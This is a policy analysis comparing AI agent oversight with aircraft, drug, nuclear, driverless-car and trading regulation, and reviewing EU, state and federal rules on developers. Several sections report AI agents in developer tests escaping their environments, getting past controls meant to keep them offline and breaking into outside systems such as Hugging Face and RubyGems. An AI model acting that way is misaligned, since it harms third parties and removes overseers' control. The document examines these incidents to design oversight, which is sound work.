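Aircraft certification is harder to apply to AI agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that aviation's software standard requires deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. An engineer who tests the software at one speed and altitude therefore knows what it will do in those conditions again. An agent may handle the same invoice differently each time, so a tester has to repeat each case many times and still learns only a failure rate.

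Aircraft designers also state limits on speed, altitude and weight in advance, and can test up to them. Nobody can write such limits for a general-purpose agent, but the invoice firm could write them for its own agent, for example by restricting it to approved suppliers and amounts of $10,000 or less. Certification would be more informative for that narrow system than for the model inside it. *Certified Safe* (2024) bases an approval scheme for AI on the FAA's certification of aircraft designs, but it also recommends regulating from early development until after deployment.

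### Medicines

A drug company usually tests a new medicine on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then thousands. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) explains that the company agrees with the FDA on "end points", the results that will count as success. For a cancer drug, a smaller tumour might be used as a substitute for remission because it can be measured sooner. The FDA then weighs the drug's benefits against its harms and decides whether the company may market it.

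After the FDA approves a drug, doctors decide which patients get it, and insurers can refuse to pay for it. The FDA also collects reports of side effects and searches health records for patterns.

The painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) shows why approval is not enough. The FDA approved it in 1999, after trials in which about 5,000 patients took the drug with no visible increase in heart attacks or strokes. Its maker, Merck, later tested whether it prevented growths in the bowel, giving it to half of about 2,600 people and a placebo to the rest. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib* (Bresalier et al., 2005) reported heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 46 people on the drug and 26 on the placebo. The difference became apparent only after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after five years on the market.

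The extra risk in that trial was about one case for every 140 years of treatment. A doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would have seen roughly one extra case every three years. The doctor could not have distinguished it from the heart attacks that happen anyway, so detecting the harm required a comparison group.

Agents could cause harm that is just as hard to see. If a new model began overpaying suppliers by 1%, the invoice firm might blame rising prices. A large operator could detect the change by sending a random share of its invoices to the old model, or to a clerk, and comparing the totals.

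The comparison with medicines fails because AI products change sooner. A Vioxx tablet sold in 2004 had the same active ingredient as one sold in 1999, so five years of evidence all concerned one drug. The AI Now Institute similarly contrasts a drug, "a fixed object", with AI systems that keep changing. Developers often replace a model within months, so evidence of a slow harm could arrive after customers have moved on to the next version.

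The FDA also has far more money than the US government's centre for testing AI models. Its 2024 budget was $7.2 billion, about 700 times what the centre receives, although the FDA also has to oversee food, cosmetics and medical devices.

### Nuclear plants

An American company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build and operate a reactor, and Stix and colleagues note that this includes reactors meant only for testing. Once a plant is running, NRC inspectors work there full-time. They are government employees, so the company cannot withdraw their access the way an AI company can with evaluators it has invited.

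A nuclear plant must also have controls that work while it operates. Its safety systems must respond the same way every time and within tight time limits, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requirement for accident prevention features as directly applicable to AI.

Many nuclear plants also physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. If the separation were complete, an agent would have no connection to exploit. Heidy Khlaaf, who did not consider OpenAI's test environment truly sealed, told Booth that nuclear plants and big technology companies have very different ideas of what is safe.

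Physical isolation would suit hacking tests and the storage of model weights, but not an agent that needs a connection to do its job.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) also argues that AI should meet the nuclear industry's standards of proof, at least in military use. The first risk analyses, made during the Cold War for nuclear and other systems, established how much risk society would accept, and engineers still judge safety-critical systems against those thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that the companies replace established methods and terms with vague ones that lower the standard.

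A numerical threshold is harder to evade than a promise to be responsible, but nuclear regulators can use one partly because they know how reactors fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guideline for serious damage to a reactor's core is less than one chance in 10,000 per year. Engineers estimate a reactor's risk from how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail and how those failures could combine. A developer has no comparable list of parts for a language model, so it would have to run the model an enormous number of times to demonstrate a very low failure rate.

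In AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, the nuclear engineer Sofia Guerra attributes the industry's safety to the time it spends on licensing and on learning from what goes wrong, and puts less weight on physical design than one might expect. An AI company could learn from its failures in the same way, even though it has none of a nuclear plant's hardware.

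### Cars and driverless cars

Governments usually regulate cars and drivers separately. Vehicle standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a car meets them, and the government can later require a recall. States license drivers, and traffic law limits what drivers may do, however well their cars score in crash tests. This separation is close to Oswal and Cadeddu's distinction between a model's behaviour and its authority.

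With driverless cars, the same company designs the driving software and operates the cars. In California, the company needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can change them after the cars are on the road.

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi operator, reports that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, based on more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). It also tests in stages, on closed courses before public roads (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

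On November 11, the DMV banned Waymo's cars from California's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo replied that the incidents near the Highway 101 site had involved no collisions or injuries. The ban covers both the company's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

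Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. It had been driving on them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which California's order does not cover (Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Safety problems had now interrupted its freeway rides in California twice in 2026, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Its cars kept running on city streets, where they provided more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune.

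The safety figures and the ban are compatible. The 82% is an average over all of Waymo's driving, and construction closures are a tiny part of it, so a serious weakness there could leave the average almost unchanged. The figure also counts injuries, so it leaves out cars that enter a closure without hurting anyone, even though a later entry could injure a worker.

Even 270 million miles is too few to settle whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. By the rule of three, driving that far without a death would rule out only rates above about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. That is close to the average for American drivers, so even a perfect record would barely show a difference.

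The DMV's order is the best model here for controlling a released agent. It withdrew one permission and left the others in place. A regulator could stop a particular agent from paying new accounts but let it keep paying established ones, which would disrupt its users much less than a ban on the product. A partial restriction is also useful when no repair is ready. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported that one of the two recalls still had no fix at the end of November.

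*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes an automotive standard for "unknown unsafe scenarios", in which every component works as designed but the sensors are not good enough for the situation. An AI agent that pays a convincing forged invoice fails in much the same way.

But a car has one task and performs it in public. Another driver filmed the Waymo that tried to pass the highway patrol. Nobody sees an agent change a line in a database unless somebody reads the log. Responsibility is also easier to assign for a car, because the DMV had only one company to restrict. For the invoice agent, a regulator would have to choose among the firm using it, the model's developer and whoever wrote the software that connects them.

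### Automated trading

Brokers give trading programs access to stock exchanges, where a program can send thousands of orders before a person has read one. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires brokers to apply controls before an order enters the market (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010).

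The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker's systems to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. With limited exceptions, the broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control", even when a customer's program decides what to trade. The broker must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

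Knight Capital, a firm that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, became the best-known failure under the rule. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out what happened:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the function that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the feature.
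2. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old on-switch. A technician missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
3. On August 1, seven servers handled customers' orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it could no longer tell that it had bought or sold enough.
4. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

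Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw an unusual position building up. Their monitoring tool displayed positions but did not show the limits or stop orders, and Knight had no procedures for responding to such an incident.

Knight's new code worked on all seven servers that had it. The code could have passed a release test, because the fault lay in how Knight installed it alongside old code. An operator can make the same kind of mistake with an agent by giving a well-tested model an old login that still has administrator rights.

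A cap connected to the order system would have greatly reduced Knight's losses. Its unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of almost $150 million a minute, so a $100 million limit that blocked further orders would have taken effect in under a minute. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million instead of $460 million. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that a simple cap can prevent most of the loss even when nobody understands the fault.

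The market access rule had already applied to Knight for a year. Knight had set limits, including a $2 million limit on the account where many of the unwanted positions collected, but it had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the first case under the rule. The loss was about 38 times the fine, yet the prospect of such a loss had not made Knight careful. This weakens the case for leaving limits on agents to the firms whose money is at stake.

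Some firms still fail to carry out this duty properly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of recent inspections by the brokerage industry's own regulator, describes firms that set unreasonable limits, left some types of order out of the checks, or let an exchange choose the limits for them. Others relied on a supplier's tools without understanding how they worked. FINRA recommends testing whether a "hard" block stops an order, and requiring staff to record why they released an order that a "soft" block had held for review. The invoice firm could adopt both practices.

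Trading is the closest comparison for an agent that handles payments, because the check applies to the action regardless of who or what chose it. The comparison gets weaker as an agent's actions get harder to measure. An order consists of a few facts, such as a share, a price and a quantity, and a program can compare each with a limit. An email to a supplier has no number that shows whether it discloses a secret, so a regulator would learn little from the market access rule about how to check such an email before the agent sends it.

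### How agents differ

The table is a rough summary, and most of its entries have exceptions. For example, doctors can prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, and nuclear plants sometimes share a faulty design.

| | Purpose | Ways to fail | Same fault in every copy | Attackers | Stopping it | Responsible in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | Fixed | Mostly known | Design faults, but not wear | Rare | Regulators ground the model | Airline and pilot |
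| Medicines | Mostly fixed | Some side effects unknown | Yes, though patients differ | Rare | Maker withdraws it | Maker and doctor |
| Nuclear plants | Fixed | Mostly known | Only in shared designs | Planned for | Operator shuts the plant down | Licensed operator |
| Driverless cars | Fixed | Many rare situations | Yes | Uncommon so far | State restricts the permit | Operating company |
| Automated trading | Fixed | Known for single orders | Within a firm | Market manipulators | Broker blocks orders | Broker |
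| AI agents | Often open-ended | Partly unknown | Yes, for each model | Common | Possible only if somebody hosts the model | Often unclear |

The factors in the first two columns mostly determine how much testing before use can achieve. An operator can improve both for an agent by giving it a narrow job. An agent with three tools and one mailbox is much more like a trading program than a general assistant is, even if the agent and the assistant use the same model.

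Copied faults are a problem because engineers get much of their safety from components that fail independently. If a plant has two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 attempts, both fail together about once in a million, provided no common cause affects them. Suppose the invoice firm has a second copy of its model check the first. If half of the bad invoices that get past the first copy also get past the second, a failure rate of one in 1,000 falls only to one in 2,000. A fixed rule or a phone call to the supplier would usually prevent more failures, since a forged letterhead that gets past the model does not affect either. One advantage of copies is that a developer can correct every hosted one at once.

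Attackers such as fraudsters reduce the value of old test results because, unlike a storm that wrecks an aircraft, they look for weaknesses the tests missed. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI while people use it, and found that 15 rest on technology already in commercial use. But those ratings assume a cooperative operator and users of low to medium ability. The operator can also be the attacker, and none of the 20 was adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

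Airlines and brokers cooperate with regulators partly because they could lose their licences, a threat that doesn't apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model. None of the five industries has solved this problem, because none sells a product that a buyer can copy without limit and modify in private.

### The case against analogies

The AI Now Institute brought together experts on medicines and AI, including doctors, lawyers and former officials, to consider whether AI needs an equivalent of the FDA. Its review is the most useful criticism because it takes the FDA seriously and argues neither for nor against a new agency. The institute calls an "FDA for AI" "a blunt metaphor" and instead considers which of the FDA's powers would work at which stage.

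The review's main objection is that the FDA works best when it judges a finished product for a stated use, while a general-purpose model has no defined set of uses and probably no one could identify all its possible harms in advance. The review suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks spreading through a whole system, may suit general models better. FDA-style approval would then suit the invoice agent, or a system that reads X-rays, better than it would suit the model they are built on.

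The review also found that the FDA's power falls sharply once a drug is on sale. Before approval, a company has to answer the FDA's questions if it wants to sell the drug. Afterwards, the FDA can still act, but less effectively. People who want strong control over released AI agents are therefore drawing on the FDA's weaker powers, while those who want approval at release would have to apply its stronger powers to products that keep changing.

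If the FDA approves a drug too easily, doctors and insurers can still refuse it, and patients can sue. AI has few equivalent checks so far. The person who buys an AI system is also often not the person it affects, as when an employer uses one to screen applicants. A supplier whose bills an agent keeps rejecting did not choose that agent and may not know it exists.

Critics also object to the FDA itself. It depends on fees from the companies it reviews, and its requirements can favour large firms over small ones. Thierer and Chilson, whom the review quotes, think an approval system for AI would lead to technological stagnation.

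The AI Now Institute still found part of the FDA model worth copying. Before the FDA existed, drug makers published little about what their products did, and the need for approval made them pay for the research. A requirement to document AI models and test whether they work, as well as whether they cause harm, could have a similar effect. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is more favourable to the FDA as a whole, citing its oversight from before a product's design until after its sale.

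*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* adds two difficulties with testing AI before release. AI changes so quickly that what needs testing keeps changing, and experts disagree more about what to measure than they do for a drug or an aircraft. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws a warning from disasters in aviation, nuclear power and finance, where organisations also rushed, complied for show and met standards that were easy to game. Copying those industries' rules without the pressure to follow them would reproduce the same failures.

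One defence of these analogies is that they can be useful even where they fail. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons or power. Critics of such work object that AI has many uses, exists as software and is hard to detect. Hatz replies that learning why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful. That seems right, and the lack of a parts list for a language model is an example. But this defence only justifies using analogies to raise questions, and doesn't show that a particular rule will work for AI.

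The answer also depends on which industries are compared with AI. Governments regulate aircraft, reactors and medicines heavily because they can kill people. Someone who doubts that agents need such rules could choose spreadsheets instead. A wrong formula can cost a firm millions, yet governments don't license spreadsheets or inspect their users. An agent that sorts a firm's own bills may belong with spreadsheets, but one that can break into other companies' computers belongs with aircraft, reactors and medicines.

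Regulators in all five industries combine checks before use with controls during use, and the earlier checks missed something important with the 737 MAX, Vioxx and Waymo. Release testing alone is therefore unlikely to be enough for agents of that more dangerous kind, which are harder to test than any of these products. The comparison does not show that a pilot's licence, a staged trial or a resident inspector could be adapted to work for AI. The limit on trading orders seems the most likely to carry over, but so far only to actions that a program can count or price.

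## Regulatory options that place duties on developers

Few legislators have tried to write limits for an agent's individual actions, most of which have no amount to cap, as a bank payment does. Most legislators have instead put duties on the companies that build the most capable models. A developer may have to manage risk throughout a model's life, report incidents, accept outside audits, or get approval before release. The break-in at Hugging Face is a hard case for all of these duties because it happened during OpenAI's own test and mostly involved a research model that the company never meant to release.

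### Duties across a model's life

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if it was trained using more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them, including by attacking them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

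A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details the Act's requirements. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model and the risk that it could help people build weapons of mass destruction, hack on a large scale or manipulate others. They must run lighter checks at set points during development, complete a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and monitor it afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Meta refused in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

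The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. Soares reports that it can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has sent developers its first formal requests for information, which concern protection against attack, outside testing and post-market monitoring (the duty to keep collecting evidence on a product's safety after it is sold).

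In September, reporters asked the Commission about Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development. A spokesperson answered that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. On paper, this is close to true for a model on sale in Europe, since the AI Office can inspect it, order changes and take it off the market. The claim is much less clearly true for a model still in testing.

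Article 55 supports the Commission's view that the duties cover a model's whole life, since it requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before that point. This exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes planned trials, and it is doubtful whether it covers an agent that breaks out of a simulated test.

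One way to reconcile these provisions is to read the Act as covering a model's whole history, including its training, once the model is sold. A company would then have to manage risk during development for any model it meant to sell. A model it never sold might never fall under the Act, even if it was the company's most dangerous. The Act's introductory recitals support this reading, since they treat some purely internal uses as falling outside "placing on the market."

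Under this reading, OpenAI's research model is the hard case. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did a small part of the hacking, so the Act probably applies to some of what happened. It would be strange if a regulator could investigate that part but not the rest. The institute LawAI has helped launch a scholarly commentary on this part of the Act. The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable reading.

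Even if the Commission's wide reading is right, its strongest power, withdrawing a model from sale, does little about a model that has not been released. The AI Office could still require safeguards, and a company that sells other models in Europe has a reason to comply. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin raised a further problem with Soares. A developer can reply that it has fixed the fault, or that it has shut down the model and now uses another. Pandit wants regulators to spell out what they could require to prevent the next incident, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the developer solves the safety problem. That requirement would use a product law to control a model's actions.

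Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has sufficient legal powers but lacks the political backing, staff and expertise to use them quickly. He also wants clearer rules and fines large enough to deter. More money and staff would help with released models straight away, but settling what the law covers will take an amendment, a court ruling or a test case that no company contests.

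European liability law leaves a similar gap. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori notes that under the new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He asks whether that argument should be enough, or whether somebody should examine what the company did to prevent the loss. The directive also compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have claimed compensation under it.

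### Incident reporting

A duty to report is less demanding for developers than a duty to prevent harm, and it gives the government evidence for later rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies heavily on reporting. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that under the law companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with similar laws in New York and Illinois, which also cover safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

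The laws differ most in what they count as an incident.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 training operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| What a developer must report | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Largely the same as California |
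| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a penalty of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

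California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, and nobody has suggested that the damage came near $1 billion, so the only reporting category left is the one for models that deceive their developer. California's exception for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not apply, because this test was meant to measure hacking. OpenAI's agents did get past the controls meant to keep them offline, but that is not necessarily deception, and OpenAI could also argue that the episode did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A careful lawyer could reasonably have advised the company that it did not have to report the incident to California. If it did, the deadline was August 3, 15 days after it traced the attack to its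 own agents.

The European rules fit the incident better. It is unclear whether the incident meets the Act's own definition, because that would depend on whether the damage counted as serious harm to property. The Code is clearer, since it lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches that signatories must report within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI's deadline was therefore July 24. OpenAI had already announced its role on July 21, but a public statement doesn't replace a report to the AI Office.

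California's law clearly covers the research model, assuming it passed the computing threshold, because the law defines a developer as anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, whether or not they release it. But it probably doesn't cover what the model did. European rules describe those actions fairly well, though they may not apply to the model. California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

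New York's law was not yet in force. Its 72-hour limit would have given OpenAI until July 22, but its definition would have raised the same doubts as California's. The broader version that the state legislature first passed, in June 2025, covered a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", as long as this gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. That wording describes the Hugging Face break-in much better, but it was lost when the governor negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's.

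The obvious reform is to lower the reporting threshold. The usual objection is that a small office would receive more reports than it could handle. That would be a real problem if companies had to report every blocked attempt to leave a sandbox, but the objection is much weaker for actual break-ins. Anthropic found only seven runs with a break-in when it searched its own records, and an office could read those reports even if other companies have more. A legislature could also limit the duty to unauthorised access to an outsider's systems, which a company can recognise without estimating the risk of catastrophe.

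#### The unreported RubyGems incident

A broad duty still fails if companies don't comply. In May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code for the programming language Ruby. The AI Act required a report, according to Soares, and Brussels has admitted that OpenAI did not submit one. A prompt report might have led the AI Office to ask how OpenAI contained its tests, although the office could not have forced the company to answer until its enforcement powers began in August.

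The case also bears on the dispute over unreleased models. If the Commission finds that OpenAI broke a duty to report an escape during testing, it would also be accepting that the Act covers at least some of what happens in tests. A court could still disagree with the Commission, and OpenAI might argue that the incident was not serious enough to require a report.

Companies can also report an incident late because they don't know it has happened. OpenAI recognised its agents' attack about a week late, and Anthropic found its incidents months late. Under all three laws, the reporting period starts when the company learns of an incident or has good reason to suspect one, so a company that looks less carefully will find fewer incidents to report and have longer to report them. Requiring developers to keep searchable logs and review them regularly would correct this incentive. SB 53 goes part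 of the way by requiring large developers to publish how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

At an event in August, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called voluntary reports from AI companies "insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, more visibility into internal use, and a government response planned before the next major incident. The power to investigate is probably the most valuable of these, since a report contains only what the company has found and chosen to include. A government investigator with legal powers could also have examined how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, which METR and Redwood Research's agreement with the company excluded.

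Ziosi likewise concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. She adds that the state needs better capacity to evaluate models and a plan for AI that automates its own research. The computing threshold may also need attention. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, some of the most capable models could fall below 10^26 operations, which would put them outside both state laws but still above Europe's lower threshold.

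### Internal controls and outside audits

Reports come after something has gone wrong. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, is meant to catch problems earlier by improving how the companies supervise themselves. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI, so the accord is not limited to some future system. It has four layers, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

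1. The company sets controls for its frontier models.
2. An internal team monitors the models and deals with the risks it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the findings and the response.

Banks and other large firms use similar layers to manage financial risk. Each layer checks the people below it, so one team's mistake should not go unnoticed for long. The accord also fills a gap in laws that apply only once a model is released, because an auditor can examine how a company runs its models internally.

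The layers could have helped at OpenAI, which did not run its monitors of written reasoning on the tests that led to the break-in. An auditor without special knowledge of AI would have found the omission by comparing the list of monitored systems with the list of tests. But if OpenAI had asked the auditor to look only at released products, the auditor would have had no reason to make that comparison. Similarly, Anthropic's own security drive in the spring overlooked tests that outside partners ran.

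The accord had no dates for two months. On December 3, the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company must form its internal team and hire its auditor by December 31, but the control standards are not due until January, as Stan reported. This order is awkward because a company may sign a contract with its auditor before anyone has agreed on the standards for the audit. But the gap is only a few weeks, and the parties could amend the contract.

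The larger weakness is that nothing happens to a company that misses a deadline, because the accord has no penalties (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Free Press Journal calls it "morally binding", which amounts to the same thing, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Companies still have some reason to comply, since the date is public and rivals will be watching. Outsiders will easily see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to see whether the auditor had enough access or whether the company acted on the findings.

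Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord's main gap is in its third layer, which calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was judging, or agree on a scope so narrow that a favourable report meant little.

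Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, and would profit from strict standards. The criticism is still sound, and the proposed remedies are common in accounting and computer security. Auditors would have to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial ties before starting, publish their methods, state what they had left out, and submit to review by another body. Desai also wants audits to combine technical testers, who understand models, with people experienced in checking a company's procedures.

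Financial auditing shows why disclosure may not be enough. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audited and created a board to inspect the auditors. Congress could do the same for AI auditors, but it would have fewer qualified people to draw on, because many of those who know how to test a frontier model work for the developers, used to work for them, or hope to.

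Audit frequency also matters for agents, since an annual audit could miss several new models. Desai describes a new service from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the company AIUC that combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Such a service could cover both the developer of a model and a firm that sells an invoice agent built on it. Desai acknowledges that the price would have to suit small companies too.

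### Approval before release

Licensing is the strictest of the four options, and no US law requires it. It would require developers to get approval from the government, or a body the government trusts, before releasing a model. This would turn Stuart Russell's argument about the burden of proof into law.

Congress considered several weaker or vaguer versions in 2026. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a bill in 2025 for a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they pressed for a vote in September 2026, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". It also describes a House bill that would require AI systems to have a "kill switch" for a person to activate, which would be a control on action built in by the developer.

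The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would have created a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary might have been able to ask for proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also have blocked a release, subject to a challenge in federal court, and that the draft would have overridden state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests.

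Bipartisan AI safety talks in the Senate had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

The midterm elections in November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027, and stronger proposals followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

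| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Main rule | No release without approval | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release | No binding federal safety standards |
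| Status in early December | Introduced | Discussion draft | Revised bill |

MONITOR is the leading proposal for release approval in the strict sense. Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE the strongest of the three proposals overall. It is also the only one with sponsors from both parties.

A licensing requirement differs from a power to block because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under a power to block, a model with unclear test results goes on sale unless an official is prepared to call it dangerous and defend that decision in court. A licensing requirement would hold the model back, but it would also delay a larger number of harmless products, and the delays would be longer if the regulator were short of staff.

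An approval rule that applied only to release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI would never have sought approval for its research model. SAFE would come closer to preventing such an attack, because its evaluators would also test models before internal use. Even those tests might have been too late or counterproductive, since the agents escaped during testing. Two other SAFE provisions seem more relevant. The first would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so Hugging Face could have claimed compensation from OpenAI. The second would let the regulator require a set level of human oversight and limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

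The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds mandatory incident reports, civil penalties and due process to the list. SAFE thus combines all four options, which makes it less dependent on release tests than MONITOR and harder to enact. Like MONITOR, it still lets the operator set most of an agent's permissions.

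SAFE's biggest weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in July 2027, they would start in January 2029. LawAI has published a different way to time a rule, called an automatability trigger, under which the rule would start once an AI system could check compliance cheaply and accurately. In LawAI's example, the check would cost at most $10,000 per model and have error rates of no more than 1%. The trigger suits paperwork, which AI can already do well, better than it suits dangerous agents, because they may arrive before there is a reliable way to check them.

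The bills' treatment of state law has changed most. An earlier draft of FRONTIER, from June, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. This protects SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but the bills lose some support from companies that wanted one national rule in exchange for accepting regulation. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who helped write the June draft, is still talking to Trahan but has not formally joined the revised bill.

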